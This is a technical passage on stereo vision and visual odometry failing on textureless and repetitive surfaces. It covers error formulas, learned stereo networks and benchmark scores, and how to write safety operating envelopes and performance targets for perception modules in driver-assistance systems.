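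### Blank surfaces flatten the matching cost

Matthies and colleagues also derived how precisely an algorithm can locate the best shift. Close to the true shift d, the cost of a trial shift s is roughly a parabola:

cost ≈ a(s − d)² + 2b(s − d) + c

Here a is the sum, over all pixels in the patch, of the squared horizontal brightness gradient Ix, which is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. The term b comes from image noise and has a variance of 2σ²a, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and c does not depend on s. The noise tilts the parabola and moves its lowest point by b/a. Dividing the variance of b by a² gives the variance of the disparity:

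variance of d ≈ 2σ² / ΣIx²

The derivation assumes that the noise is equally strong in both images and independent from pixel to pixel. It also assumes that both cameras record the same brightness, that every pixel in the patch has the same shift, and that the search is already close to the right answer. Matthies and colleagues present the result as the variance of this method. *DSER* (2025), a paper on cameras that record a scene from many viewpoints at once, derives a formula of the same form for the Cramér-Rao bound, the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have. Under the assumptions above, the two-image formula is also a Cramér-Rao bound, so an algorithm can only beat it by using information from outside the patch.

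Suppose the patch is 11 by 11 pixels, the object is 35 metres away and σ is 2 grey levels out of 256, the noise level Matthies and colleagues reported for their equipment.

| | Detailed surface | Nearly blank surface |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square gradient (grey levels per pixel) | 10 | 0.2 |
| ΣIx² over 121 pixels | 12,100 | 4.84 |
| Standard deviation of the disparity | 0.03 px | 1.3 px |
| Resulting distance error | 0.09 m | 4.5 m |

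A gradient fifty times weaker makes the error fifty times larger. The 4.5-metre error is a lower limit, and a real matcher would probably do worse, because the calculation assumes a search already close to the answer, and that assumption fails here. A shift that is wrong by 5 pixels raises the expected matching cost by only 4.84 × 5², or 121, while noise alone makes the cost vary by about 100 between shifts. The matcher could therefore easily settle on a disparity of 5 or 15 pixels instead of 10, which would put the wall at 70 or 23 metres.

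At longer range, even the conversion to distance fails. *MAC-VO* (2024), a learned stereo visual odometry system, converts disparity uncertainty into distance uncertainty with the same kind of approximation as the error rule above. The conversion requires the assumption that a disparity of zero or less is practically impossible. At 200 metres, the example camera has a disparity of 1.75 pixels. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.3 pixels, about 9% of measurements would be zero or negative, values that correspond to no distance.

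The variance formula can also understate the error on real images, because noise produces gradients of its own. If software estimates the gradient at a pixel as half the difference between its two neighbours, a perfectly uniform wall with σ = 2 yields a root-mean-square gradient of about 1.4. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.18 pixels, or 0.6 metres at a distance of 35 metres, which looks fairly good even though the wall contains no information about its distance. Developers therefore have to subtract the contribution from noise, and below a certain contrast they can only treat the surface as blank.

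Where there is some texture, the formula works well. Matthies and colleagues photographed a flat poster from half a metre away, moving the camera one millimetre between images. They grouped the measurements by predicted variance and calculated the actual scatter in each group. Scatter rose nearly linearly with predicted variance, although the slope was off because the team had misjudged the noise. After eleven images, the distance error was about 0.5% at edges in the picture and just over 2% across the whole image. Part of that difference came from a bias near gradual changes in brightness.

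A smooth distance map is no evidence that the distances are right. Two 11-by-11 patches whose centres are one pixel apart share 110 of their 121 pixels, so the distances estimated from them share most of their noise and tend to be wrong in the same direction. On a blank wall, these shared errors can produce a smooth bulge that looks like a real surface.

The same arithmetic applies to motion. A drone hovers 10 metres above smooth sand with a downward-facing camera of the same focal length. An error of 1.3 pixels is only 1.3 centimetres on the ground, but at 30 images per second it makes the speed estimated from that patch wrong by about 0.4 metres per second.

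### Repeating surfaces offer several good answers

Suppose the example car is 35 metres from a fence of identical vertical bars spaced 0.12 metres apart. In the image, the bars repeat every 1,000 × 0.12/35, or about 3.4 pixels. The correct disparity is 10 pixels, but disparities of 13.4 and 6.6 pixels, which correspond to distances of about 26 and 53 metres, fit just as well.

These errors stay in the same proportion to the true distance as the car gets closer. If the algorithm matches a bar with its neighbour, the measured distance is

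Z' = Z × B / (B ± p)

where p is the spacing of the bars. For this fence, the result is always 0.74 or 1.52 times the true distance. At 50 kilometres an hour, the braking rule described earlier requires 40 metres. If the stereo module keeps choosing the farther match, it reports 40 metres when the fence is only 26 metres away.

The variance formula cannot detect a false match on a repeating surface, because it assumes that the chosen minimum is the right one and describes only the scatter around it. Each false minimum is as sharp as the true one, so with a root-mean-square gradient of 10, the standard deviation of the disparity is again 0.03 pixels. The module could report 53.3 metres with an uncertainty of 0.2 metres for a fence that is 18 metres closer. High local variance is therefore a useful sign of missing texture, but the formula cannot be used to rule out repetition.

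False matches can occur without a regular pattern. Zendel and colleagues list the case of two objects of different sizes that look identical and stand on the same image row. A small traffic cone nearby and a large one farther away might look like this. They found no usable example of this case in the stereo data sets they examined.

In visual odometry, a repeating surface can hide motion. If a drone flies at 9 metres per second over paving slabs 0.3 metres long and takes 30 images per second, it advances by exactly one slab between images. Each image of the slabs looks like the last one, so a matcher that chooses the smallest shift that fits will estimate that the drone is standing still.

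### Measuring texture and ambiguity

For a stereo camera, ΣIx² is the natural measure of texture, because the search runs along the row. Visual odometry has to find a shift in two directions, so it also needs the vertical gradient Iy. The structure tensor combines both in a small matrix, with each sum taken over the patch:

```
ΣIx²     ΣIxIy
ΣIxIy    ΣIy²
```

Its two eigenvalues are the summed squared gradients in the directions in which brightness changes most and least. Matching is least precise in the direction of least change, where the variance is 2σ² divided by the smaller eigenvalue. Both eigenvalues are close to zero on a blank patch, but only the smaller one is on a straight edge, because the patch can slide along the edge without changing. Matthies and colleagues saw this with a thin antenna on a model building. The antenna appeared in the distance map when the camera moved sideways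 but not when it moved up and down, along the antenna.

The usual measure of ambiguity is the matching cost of the best match divided by that of the second best. The second best can't be a shift immediately next to the best one, since adjacent shifts nearly always have similar costs. The ratio is near 0 when the best match is much better than any other, and near 1 when another match is almost as good.

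| Surface, for a patch of 121 pixels | ΣIx² | Smaller eigenvalue | Best to second-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth painted wall | Low | Low | Near 1 |
| Long horizontal rail | Low | Low | Near 1 |
| Fence of identical vertical bars | High | Low | Near 1 |
| Wall of identical square tiles | High | High | Near 1 |
| Façade with irregular detail | High | High | Well below 1 |

The tiled wall passes both texture tests and fails only on the ratio. The ratio also responds to blank walls, but it is unreliable with small patches. For the four-pixel blank patch in the first example, it is 2/11, or 0.18, which looks like a clear best match. Block matchers that compare patches this way commonly use both texture and ratio tests. Huang's matcher has a texture threshold that rejects areas with little detail and a uniqueness ratio that rejects ambiguous matches. Software can compute these values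 from the images while the vehicle is driving, so they could also be used to state a module's limits and monitor them.

Other common checks mostly repeat one half of this. *Dense Disparity Estimation in Ego-motion Reduced Search Space* (2017) derives the variance of a match from the slope of the cost beside the minimum. A gentle slope means an imprecise disparity, so the check flags walls but not the fence. Huang's system also searches backwards, from the matched patch in the right image to the left one, and accepts the match only if the search ends close to where it started. According to Huang, this filters out repetitive textures as well as areas with insufficient structure. It should catch many false matches on a fence, since noise may make a different bar fit best on the way back. But if the same wrong pair of bars fits best in both directions, the check accepts the match.

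### When whole places look alike

A robot that has lost track of its position can use place recognition, which compares the current camera image with stored images of places the robot has visited. Place recognition has the fence problem on a larger scale. In a hotel where every floor has the same doors, carpet and lamps, the third-floor corridor may match the stored image of the second-floor corridor almost perfectly. The robot then places itself on the wrong floor, even though its estimated position within the floor may be accurate to a few centimetres.

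The ratio test helps if the robot has stored both corridors, because the two matches will be almost equally good. If it has visited only the second floor, the third-floor corridor produces a single excellent match, with no close second, and passes the test. A stereo matcher has the same problem when its search range covers only one of several similar bars, but a robot in a new building normally faces it.

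Blank and repeating surfaces are familiar problems in robotics. *IVOA* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2019) notes that vision-based perception may assume, among other things, that scenes are rich in texture and contain no features that look alike. In one of the paper's test scenes, a stereo obstacle detector failed to detect a textureless wall.

### Adding texture or context

The most direct remedy for a blank surface is to project a pattern onto it, as the Kinect does with infrared light. An irregular pattern works best, because a regular one would turn the blank surface into a repeating one. Sunlight limits this method on the road. Rabiee and Biswas used a Kinect to obtain reference distances for their robot, and sunlight interfered with it so much that they could collect outdoor data only when there was little sun. The method is also limited by range. *Cubic Range Error Model for Stereo Vision with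 Illuminators* (2018) models the error of stereo cameras with their own lighting as growing with the cube of the distance, compared with the square for ordinary stereo cameras, so doubling the distance makes the error eight times as large instead of four.

A larger patch captures more of the surface's texture. With 33 by 33 pixels, the lower limit for the nearly blank surface falls from 4.5 to 1.5 metres. But a larger patch is also more likely to include objects at other distances, which violates the assumption that the whole patch shifts by the same amount. Huang's system tries to avoid this by first detecting the vehicle and then combining hundreds of pixels inside its outline. It also replaces brightness with the census transform, which records only whether each neighbouring pixel is brighter than the central one and is therefore insensitive to exposure differences between the cameras.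 But the transform adds no texture, and on a uniform wall the result of each comparison depends on noise.

Semi-global matching uses context from the whole image. It adds a small penalty if the disparities of neighbouring pixels differ by one pixel and a larger penalty if they differ by more. The edges of a blank wall, where there is something to match, then determine the distances in the middle. This works well if the wall is flat, but the algorithm will fill in a recess that has no visible edge. The penalties help little with a fence of repeating bars, because a fence whose bars are all matched one position too far is just as smooth as the correct one. Only the end posts can reveal the error. Trained networks also learn from examples how surfaces usually continue.

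For repetition, a better remedy is a second baseline. False matches depend on the baseline B, so a pair of cameras with a different spacing produces them at different distances. In the fence example, the wide pair's matches are consistent with a fence at 26, 35, 53 or even 111 metres. For a pair only 0.10 metres apart, 35 metres is the only possible distance beyond 16. This pair is less precise, with 12 metres of error per pixel, but it can show which of the wide pair's answers is right. Okutomi and Kanade (1993), in *A Multiple-Baseline Stereo*, add up the matching costs of several baselines as a function of inverse distance. They show that the sum has one clear minimum even for repetitive patterns, and support this with experiments on real images.

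A moving robot can also point its camera elsewhere. In *FLAF*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) mounted a camera on a motorised head for a robot that learns a path and then repeats it. With a fixed camera, the robot lost track of its position in an area with little texture and could not learn the complete path. The robot completed the path with the new system, which turns the camera towards known landmarks and favours those it can view from an angle similar to the one from which it first recorded them. This is a good solution for finding the robot's position, since it can use any landmark, but it doesn't help measure the distance to a white trailer across the lane, because the camera has to look at the trailer itself.

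## How do learned models perform on blank and repeating surfaces?

A neural network trained for stereo can use parts of the image far from the patch, and what it has learned about typical surfaces, where patch matching fails, such as on blank walls and fences of identical bars. This has greatly reduced average errors on the standard benchmarks. How much errors have fallen on blank and repeating surfaces is much less clear, because the papers that introduce these networks mostly show such surfaces in pictures and score all surfaces together.

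### What a network adds to patch matching

*Fast-FoundationStereo* (Wen, Dewan and Birchfield, 2025) describes three steps that many current stereo networks share. First, feature extraction replaces the brightness at each location with a list of numbers that summarises its surroundings. Second, the network compares the left and right features at every shift along the row and stores the results in a cost volume, the learned counterpart of a table of matching costs. It then filters this volume so that the costs of neighbouring locations influence one another. Third, refinement corrects the disparities from the filtered volume several times.

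Learned features help on a blank wall only if they include information from beyond the wall. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Regulation and Excitation via Attention Tuning for Stereo Matching* that the usual convolutional features cover a fixed neighbourhood, so points on a plain or repeating surface get nearly the same feature values. Their framework, GREAT, adds attention, which computes each location's features as a weighted mixture of features from many other locations. One attention module works across the left image, a second works along the matching rows of both images, and a third uses the spatial features to adjust the cost volume. On a fence, attention along the row could in principle give the fifth bar different features from the sixth because the fifth is closer to the end post, but this requires an end of the fence to be in view.

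Refinement greatly improves average accuracy. On Scene Flow, a large set of computer-generated image pairs, Li and colleagues found that the average error of RAFT-Stereo, an established network, fell from 2.05 pixels after one correction to 0.55 after 32. But each correction mainly uses nearby information, and the disparity can drift on an ambiguous surface. Liu, He and Gong (2026) therefore designed *WAVE-Stereo* to add context from the whole image, at a very coarse resolution, at every third correction. Adding it at every correction raised the average error from 0.43 pixels to 0.48.

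The third ingredient is a prior, which is learned knowledge of what scenes usually look like. It often comes from Depth Anything V2, a network trained on a very large collection of images to estimate depth from a single photograph. The network can use perspective, familiar shapes and the way objects cover one another, none of which requires a match. It estimates only relative depth, so its output shows which surface is nearer but not the distance in metres.

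Wen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the single-image prior helps. They trained a small network to reproduce the features of FoundationStereo, a larger network that is accurate but slow and contains Depth Anything V2. This training reduced the small network's share of wrong pixels from 2.87% to 2.20% on the Middlebury benchmark and from 2.11% to 1.22% on the ETH3D benchmark. The copied features also contain stereo knowledge, so the prior accounts for only part of the gain.

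### Results on four benchmarks

Recent papers mostly use four collections of real images. Middlebury has 15 indoor pairs with public reference distances, ETH3D has 27 greyscale pairs from indoors and outdoors, KITTI 2015 has 200 driving scenes with sparse laser measurements, and Booster has 228 indoor pairs with many mirrors, glass panes and shiny objects. The results below are zero-shot, meaning that the network was not trained on images from the benchmark. This setting is the most relevant to an operating envelope because a car will constantly meet walls that were not in its training set.

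The table gives the percentage of pixels with a disparity error above 2 pixels on Middlebury and Booster, 1 pixel on ETH3D and 3 pixels on KITTI, unless otherwise noted in a cell. The Middlebury, Booster and ETH3D percentages exclude points that only one camera can see.

| Network | Middlebury | ETH3D | KITTI 2015 | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREAT-IGEV | 8.6 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 19.3 |
| GREATEN-IGEV, same training data | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 17.6 |
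| GREATEN with depth prior and more data | 3.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 9.8 |
| Fast-FoundationStereo | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| PromptStereo | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| WAVE-Stereo | 3.9 (over 3 px) | 0.9 (over 2 px) | 3.2 | 4.4 |

*Geometry Reinforced Efficient Attention Tuning Equipped with Normals for Robust Stereo Matching* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents GREATEN, the successor to GREAT. The first three rows come from that paper's tables. *PromptStereo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a network of the same name that builds the prior into the refinement step.

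Small differences between rows mean little because the networks were trained on different data and laboratories score them slightly differently. For IGEV-Stereo, an older network, the GREATEN and PromptStereo papers both report an error of 6.03% over all KITTI 2015 pixels. For the pixels that both cameras can see, the GREATEN paper reports 4.56% and the PromptStereo paper 5.79%. Fast-FoundationStereo has an error of 6.61% on Booster in its own paper and 7.15% in the WAVE-Stereo paper.

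The large differences reflect real progress, since RT-IGEV, an earlier real-time network, still had 7.8% wrong pixels on Middlebury and 18.2% on Booster when Wen and colleagues trained it on the same data as their own network. Their network needs 49 milliseconds per image pair on a desktop graphics card, a tenth of the time FoundationStereo needs, so a vehicle could plausibly run something like it. WAVE-Stereo uses no external depth prior and comes second in the Booster column, which suggests that varied training data and a good way of comparing the images can replace some of what the prior provides.

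### Pictures instead of scores

None of these papers reports a separate error for blank or repeating surfaces. Wen and colleagues list textureless regions among the difficulties in their example images, and Wang and colleagues point to noticeable improvements in such regions in their own examples. Example images can show that a network is able to get a wall right, but not how often it does, and authors naturally choose images in which their method does well.

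Liu and colleagues make the stronger claim that their periodic global context significantly improves the continuity of disparities in textureless regions of Middlebury and ETH3D. They support this with example images and a drop in average error across all of Scene Flow from 0.46 to 0.43 pixels. Continuity also doesn't show that the distances are right.

The best-known figure of this kind comes from Li and colleagues, who write that their network, GREAT, excels in textureless and repetitive areas, "resulting in" a 30.4% lower error than IGEV-Stereo. That figure is the fall in average error, from 0.194 to 0.135 pixels, over every pixel of the Scene Flow test set that both cameras can see, including those on brick, foliage and lettering. Slightly more precise matching on well-textured surfaces would also lower the average, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from improvement on textureless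 and repetitive ones. The share of these pixels that are wrong by more than 3 pixels fell proportionally less, from 0.63% to 0.49%.

GREAT's gain carries over only partly to real images, which suggests that it has not largely solved blank and repeating surfaces. Compared with IGEV-Stereo, its error falls from 9.5% to 8.6% on Middlebury but rises from 3.6% to 3.8% on ETH3D. In the successor paper, Li and colleagues replaced GREAT's attention with a faster version that covers fewer locations. The average error on visible Scene Flow pixels fell again, to 0.115 pixels, but the share of wrong pixels on Booster, which includes mirrors and glass, rose from 19.3% to 25.3%. Mirrors and glass are a different problem from blank walls, but the result shows that an average over rendered scenes can be a poor guide to performance on a difficult class of real surfaces.

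GREATEN addresses this by giving the network surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, which another network estimates from the images. In training, it also covers random regions with plain grey or with texture from an unrelated image while keeping the true disparity as the target. On Booster, errors of more than 2 pixels are no less common with GREATEN-IGEV than with the original IGEV-Stereo (17.6% against 17.5%), but errors of more than 8 pixels fall from 10.9% to 7.1%. That reduction would benefit a braking function, since an 8-pixel error can shift an obstacle's estimated position by tens of metres.

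### When the prior and the match disagree

A prior does not measure the wall in front of the car. It supplies the surface that was most common in similar training images, and that is correct as long as the scene is typical. PromptStereo's first estimate shows how such an expectation gets into a distance:

blend = c × match + (1 − c) × prior

The match is the disparity from the cost volume. A small network computes the match's reliability, c, as a value between 0 and 1 from the left features and the right features shifted by the estimated disparity.

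Suppose the stereo camera from the earlier examples, for which distance in metres is 350 divided by disparity in pixels, faces a plain white wall 35 metres away. The correct disparity is 10 pixels. If noise produces a match at 15 pixels, the prior gives 10.2 and c is 0.1, then the blend is 10.7 pixels, which puts the wall at 33 metres. The match alone would have put it at 23 metres, so the prior corrects most of the error, as intended.

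If a plain white box stands in front of the wall, 25 metres from the car, under light so even that no edge is visible, both cameras record the same images as before. The network must therefore produce the same output, 33 metres, which is 8 metres too far. Better training cannot remove this error, because nothing in the images distinguishes the two scenes. Invisible edges are rare on a road, but faint ones are common on overcast days. The result then depends on whether the network gives more weight to a weak edge or to its learned prior for a flat wall.

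Other surfaces put the two sources in open conflict:

| Scene | Match | Single-image prior | Correct source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat blank wall | Mostly noise | A flat wall | Prior |
| Unmarked box in front of a blank wall | Mostly noise | A flat wall | Neither |
| Large printed photograph of a street | Precise, flat surface | A street leading into the distance | Match |
| Polished lorry door that mirrors a car | Precise, but at the mirror image | A door, if it looks like one | Prior |

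The photograph and the lorry door both produce a precise match that contradicts the prior, but the match is correct for the photograph and the prior is correct for the lorry door. A network therefore has to recognise the kind of surface, because a fixed preference for either the match or the prior would fail in one of the two cases. Booster contains many scenes like the lorry door, so a good score on it partly depends on rejecting precise matches. A network tuned for Booster might do worse on printed scenes, which none of the four benchmarks is designed to test.

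*Stereo Anywhere*, a 2025 network by Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, is the main attempt to handle failures of both stereo and single-image cues. It came with MonoTrap, a data set of optical illusions chosen to mislead single-image depth estimators. Wen and colleagues credit it with robustness where stereo or single-image cues "fail independently", but on the unmarked box both fail at once, so combining them cannot help. *GREATEN* also gives a less optimistic view of priors in general, arguing that ambiguous textures still mislead the large pretrained models. It shows an example from Booster in which MonSter, a network that uses Depth Anything V2, fails.

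Repeating surfaces can weaken the combination by making the prior agree with a false match. Because the prior is only relative, PromptStereo first converts it into disparities, using the median of the matched disparities and their average deviation from it. Suppose the fence of identical bars, with a true disparity of 10 pixels, fills more than half the image, and the cost volume matches every bar with its neighbour, at 6.6 pixels. The median is then 6.6 pixels, and because the fence is also at the median of the single-image estimate, the conversion places it at 6.6 pixels too. PromptStereo feeds the difference between the two normalised maps into the refinement as a sign of inconsistent geometry, but on this fence the difference is zero. The value of c would probably also be high, because the bars have similar features. Context elsewhere in the picture, such as the road at the foot of the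 fence, might still correct the error during refinement.

Training can reinforce the preference for typical scenes. To supplement rendered images, Wen and colleagues collected 1.4 million real stereo pairs from internet videos and used FoundationStereo's disparities as the answers. To filter out its mistakes, they compared the surface directions implied by its disparities with those from a separate single-image estimator, and discarded samples in which the two did not agree well enough. This filtering is sensible, and it made every network they tested on the new data more accurate. But the two would disagree on a printed street or an oddly shaped wall even if the stereo result were right, so the filter tends to remove examples from which a network could learn exceptions to typical scenes. It also misses cases where both estimates make the same mistake, which is quite possible because FoundationStereo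 itself contains a single-image prior.

### Look-alike places and learned motion

The same problem arises when a network combines photographs taken from different positions. Reconstruction networks such as MASt3R and VGGT take two or more images and produce a three-dimensional model directly, without a separate matching step that an engineer could inspect. If a building has two identical façades, photographs of the front and back may look like two views of one wall, and the network then places both façades in the same position. *Doppelgangers++*, a 2025 method by Xiangli and colleagues, trains a separate classifier on features from MASt3R to decide whether two photographs show the same surface or two similar ones. Those features evidently contain some of the small differences between the façades, but the classifier's usefulness suggests that good matching alone does not reliably tell them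 apart.

Blank and repeating surfaces also cause problems for learned odometry. Images of smooth sand contain almost no evidence of movement, so a network may predict the motions that were common in its training recordings. These predictions would work well for a drone cruising at its usual speed but badly during an unexpected gust. Over identical paving slabs, several speeds fit the images, and the network is again likely to pick the most familiar one. In both cases, a wrong path could still look smooth and believable, as a filled-in wall does. The error also lasts longer than in stereo, because it shifts every later position estimate until the system recognises a known place.

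### Object detection in difficult conditions

Object detection does have a data set built around SOTIF, called PeSOTIF, which contains 1,126 traffic images chosen because they tend to cause perception failures. One part shows degraded conditions, either natural, such as rain, or added by hand to real images, such as artificial glare. The other part shows common vehicles and unusual objects such as overturned trucks. *A Comparative Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for 2D Object Detection* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses PeSOTIF to compare ten general models that process images and text with two specialised detectors, YOLOv5 and the newer RT-DETRv4. The general models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no special training for the task.

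Google's Gemini 3 had the best overall precision and recall (the share of real objects found) when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of their combined area. With stricter overlap limits included, RT-DETRv4 was slightly ahead, at 0.420 against 0.407. Gemini 3 led in natural bad conditions, but on the handcrafted images YOLOv5, the oldest design in the test, had the highest precision and RT-DETRv4 the highest recall. So broad knowledge of the world helps here too, but the overall ranking again does not hold in every condition.

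The test may explain part of the gap in precise positioning. Zhou and colleagues asked the general models for coordinates as fractions of the image size, with two decimal places. In an image 800 pixels wide, this limits horizontal coordinates to steps of 8 pixels, so rounding can shift them by up to 4 pixels. If a correctly sized box around a pedestrian 16 pixels wide is shifted sideways by 4 pixels, its overlap with the true box (intersection over union) is only 60%, which passes the lenient limit but fails most of the strict ones.

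### What average scores leave unknown

A developer who wants to include plain walls in an operating envelope needs to know the network's error on plain walls. Suppose a network has 3% wrong pixels overall and blank surfaces make up 4% of the benchmark. The network would get the same score if it were wrong on half of all blank pixels and about 1% of the rest, or on 3% of both. Researchers could distinguish these cases without recording new images by sorting the pixels of existing benchmarks according to local texture and the ratio between the best and second-best match, then reporting the error for each group. Middlebury and Booster would suit this better than KITTI, because KITTI's laser data has gaps.

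Average scores can hide how much a network's accuracy varies with the weather. Wang and colleagues tested PromptStereo on 500 driving scenes in each of four weather conditions. It got 3.3% of pixels wrong in sunshine, 3.1% under cloud and 2.7% in fog, but 10.3% in rain. MonSter is worse than PromptStereo on all four benchmarks in the table above, but got only 5.4% wrong in rain. Anyone choosing between the two by average score would have picked the one with nearly twice the error rate in rain. The ranking of networks may well reverse in a similar way on blank or repeating surfaces.

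Averages over pixels also hide the worst cases. In a set of 200 images, a complete failure on one image adds only half a percentage point to the average error rate, about as much as small errors scattered along object edges in all 200. The two are very different for a car, because the failed image could be the one showing the white trailer across the lane.

Benchmark error thresholds can also allow large errors in distance. KITTI counts a disparity error of up to 3 pixels as correct. With the example camera, a network could place an obstacle at 49 metres when it is 35 metres away and still be within that threshold. If the fence of identical bars stood 70 metres away, matching each bar with its neighbour would shift the disparity by only 1.7 pixels, so the network could report 106 metres and also be scored as correct. A performance target for braking has to be in metres or a percentage of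 the distance, and a benchmark score in pixels cannot be converted to either without the distances at which the errors occurred.

The benchmark scores don't show how many errors are confident ones, meaning wrong distances that the module presents as reliable. PromptStereo computes a reliability value for its initial match, but the benchmark results measure only the final disparities. Two networks that each get 3% of pixels wrong would have the same score on every benchmark in this section, even if one marks 90% of its errors as doubtful and the other marks only 10%. The braking function would then accept wrong distances for 0.3% of all pixels from the first network and 2.7% from the second.

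## How is an operating envelope written for a learned perception module?

Car makers already tell drivers where a camera works badly, usually in the owner's manual. An operating envelope describes many of the same limits, but it must be written so that engineers can test them and a computer can evaluate them while the car is moving.

### Limits in the owner's manual

Subaru's EyeSight is a driver-assistance system that recognises vehicles, obstacles and lanes with a stereo camera. In the Japanese manual for the XV, Subaru (2017) lists conditions in which EyeSight has difficulty recognising what is ahead and may temporarily stop working. They include fences, walls or shutters that have either no pattern or a uniform one, such as stripes or brick, and surroundings of a single colour, such as a snow-covered landscape. Subaru (2021) and Subaru (2023), both English-language manuals, repeat the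 warning about fences, walls and shutters. Subaru's European website refers drivers to the manual for the limits of each function and states that the manual takes precedence where it differs from the website.

This advice is useful and agrees well with the expert checklist for stereo vision, but it cannot serve as a specification because no test result could contradict it. The warning holds if EyeSight misses a striped shutter altogether, and also if it recognises the shutter from 60 metres away, since recognition might still be harder than usual. A tester would need to know how uniform the stripes have to be, how far away the shutter is and how many misses are too many. Owners cannot find this out for themselves either, because Subaru's 2017 manual reasonably tells them not to try out the automatic braking.

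Drivers will also struggle to notice when the warning applies. Subaru explains that the camera resembles the human eye, so whatever makes it hard for the driver to see ahead also affects the camera. This explanation helps drivers recognize that fog is a problem, but not that a striped shutter is, because they can see the shutter clearly.

The manual gives numerical limits for quantities the car measures. In the 2017 edition, the automatic braking does not work below about 1 or above about 160 kilometres an hour. It cannot prevent a collision if the car is approaching a vehicle at a relative speed of more than 50 kilometres an hour, or a pedestrian at more than 35. Engineers can test such limits on a track, and the car can compare its own speed with them. An envelope has to define limits on the texture of walls that engineers can also test and the car can also check.

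A warning in the manual also does not remove the risk from the developers' analysis. ISO classes switching on a system outside the ODD given in the manual as direct misuse, whether or not the car could have prevented it, and such misuse remains a potential triggering condition. The entry on walls does not set such a boundary, because Subaru tells drivers to switch off the automatic braking in some conditions, such as wrong tyre pressure, but has no such instruction for blank walls.

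### From a warning to a specification

The conditions in an envelope come from the analysis of triggering conditions. For a stereo module, that analysis produces entries such as "no texture" and "spatial periodic", along with distance and light. Each entry then needs a measurable variable with a range and a unit, such as the summed squared brightness gradient of a patch, rather than a label like "brick".

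Developers also have to decide what the range applies to. A limit on the average texture of the whole image would exclude a detailed obstacle in front of a large blank wall and accept a plain white trailer on a road lined with trees. For a stereo module, applying the limit to each patch makes more sense. An object detector might need limits for each object, and visual odometry might need them for each pair of images.

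The next step is to decide which output and which error matter, because the same error can affect two functions very differently. Overestimating a distance delays automatic braking, while underestimating it may cause unnecessary braking, so a target for braking should limit the two errors separately.

Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance target" without defining it. Their own target shows how many details developers have to settle. It applies to a group of neural networks that detects cars in lidar data and rejects detections whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A detection is correct if its box and a real car's box share at least half of their combined volume, and each car can have only one correct detection. The share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated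 for each frame and then averaged over all frames, must stay below a limit.

The share of wrong detections can differ depending on whether it is averaged over frames or calculated from all detections pooled together. Suppose the module accepts one detection in one frame, which is wrong, and nine in another, which are all correct. The shares for the two frames are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, while the pooled share is 10%. Neither figure is more correct, so a limit of "at most 10% wrong detections" is ambiguous unless the envelope specifies how the share is calculated.

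A module can meet Patel and Jung's target by accepting detections in very few frames, because a frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones. If the module accepts detections in only 5% of frames, it will meet a limit of 10% even if all of them are wrong. Patel and Jung therefore also report retention, the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts. An envelope also needs a minimum retention, because each time the module rejects a correct detection, a car is missing from the motion planner's input.

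### Deriving the target from the vehicle's criterion

The hands-off driving function of Abbaspour and colleagues provides a worked derivation. It starts from a general requirement that the vehicle use diverse sensors to make sure it is inside its ODD. From this they derive limits for the perception module that makes the check:

- It must classify the car's position as inside or outside the ODD correctly at least 99% of the time.
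- It may make no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- It must compute a confidence score at least five times a second, and if the score falls below 0.80, the vehicle must alert the driver and start to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

Abbaspour and colleagues present the numbers as a proof of concept, and the effect of the two limits depends on how errors are counted. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% allows 1,800 of these to be wrong, while the hourly limit allows one. If each wrong classification counts separately, the 99% limit is redundant, because a module that meets the hourly limit is right more than 99.999% of the time. The 99% limit adds something only if an uninterrupted run of errors counts as one false classification. A single six-minute run of errors would then satisfy both limits, and a car travelling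 at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 10 kilometres in that time.

The final step is to compare the module's measured performance with the vehicle's target, for example at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 kilometres an hour, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. The vehicle therefore meets its target only if no more than one false classification in a thousand leads to an undesired event. If tests show a higher proportion, developers tighten the module's requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

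The calculation can also go from the vehicle to the module. Suppose the acceptance criterion for the car with the stereo module allows one collision caused by late braking per 10 million kilometres, and the car meets an obstacle that requires automatic braking once every 10,000 kilometres. If every late braking ends in a collision, the car can brake too late in at most one encounter in 1,000.

Suppose that 2% of these obstacles have blank or repeating surfaces, and the module is badly wrong on 5% of those. These errors alone use up the allowance of 0.001 (0.02 × 0.05). Leaving such surfaces out of the envelope does not change the result, because the car will still meet them. The risk falls only if the car responds in a way that does not rely on the module's distance estimate. If that response fails for 1% of these obstacles, they contribute 0.0002. That leaves 0.0008 for all other obstacles,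 or about one late braking in 1,250 encounters. Salay and colleagues, whose work Patel and Jung summarise, split a module's error rate across perception conditions in the same way.

An exclusion is therefore complete only when it states what the system does instead. Clause 8 of ISO 21448 has headings for several options, including changing the system, restricting the function and handing over authority. For the stereo module, these might mean adding a radar, limiting the speed and alerting the driver.

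### What the standards provide

The team that trains a module often does not build the braking function, and may work for another company. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI systems that meet their safety requirements in only part of their input space, the set of all inputs they may receive. According to Patel and Jung, developers must identify such a case and report it to the people developing the larger system that contains the module. Abbaspour and colleagues add that developers should use definitions of the input space when they derive the module's safety requirements. Developers can use a written envelope both to report where the module meets its requirements and to derive those requirements.

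The duty to report is probably the strongest reason in any of these standards for writing an envelope. The braking team cannot compensate for the fence unless it knows that the module's envelope does not cover fences. But a report in the style of the owner's manual would be of little help, because the team could not tell from "uniform patterns" when to distrust a distance.

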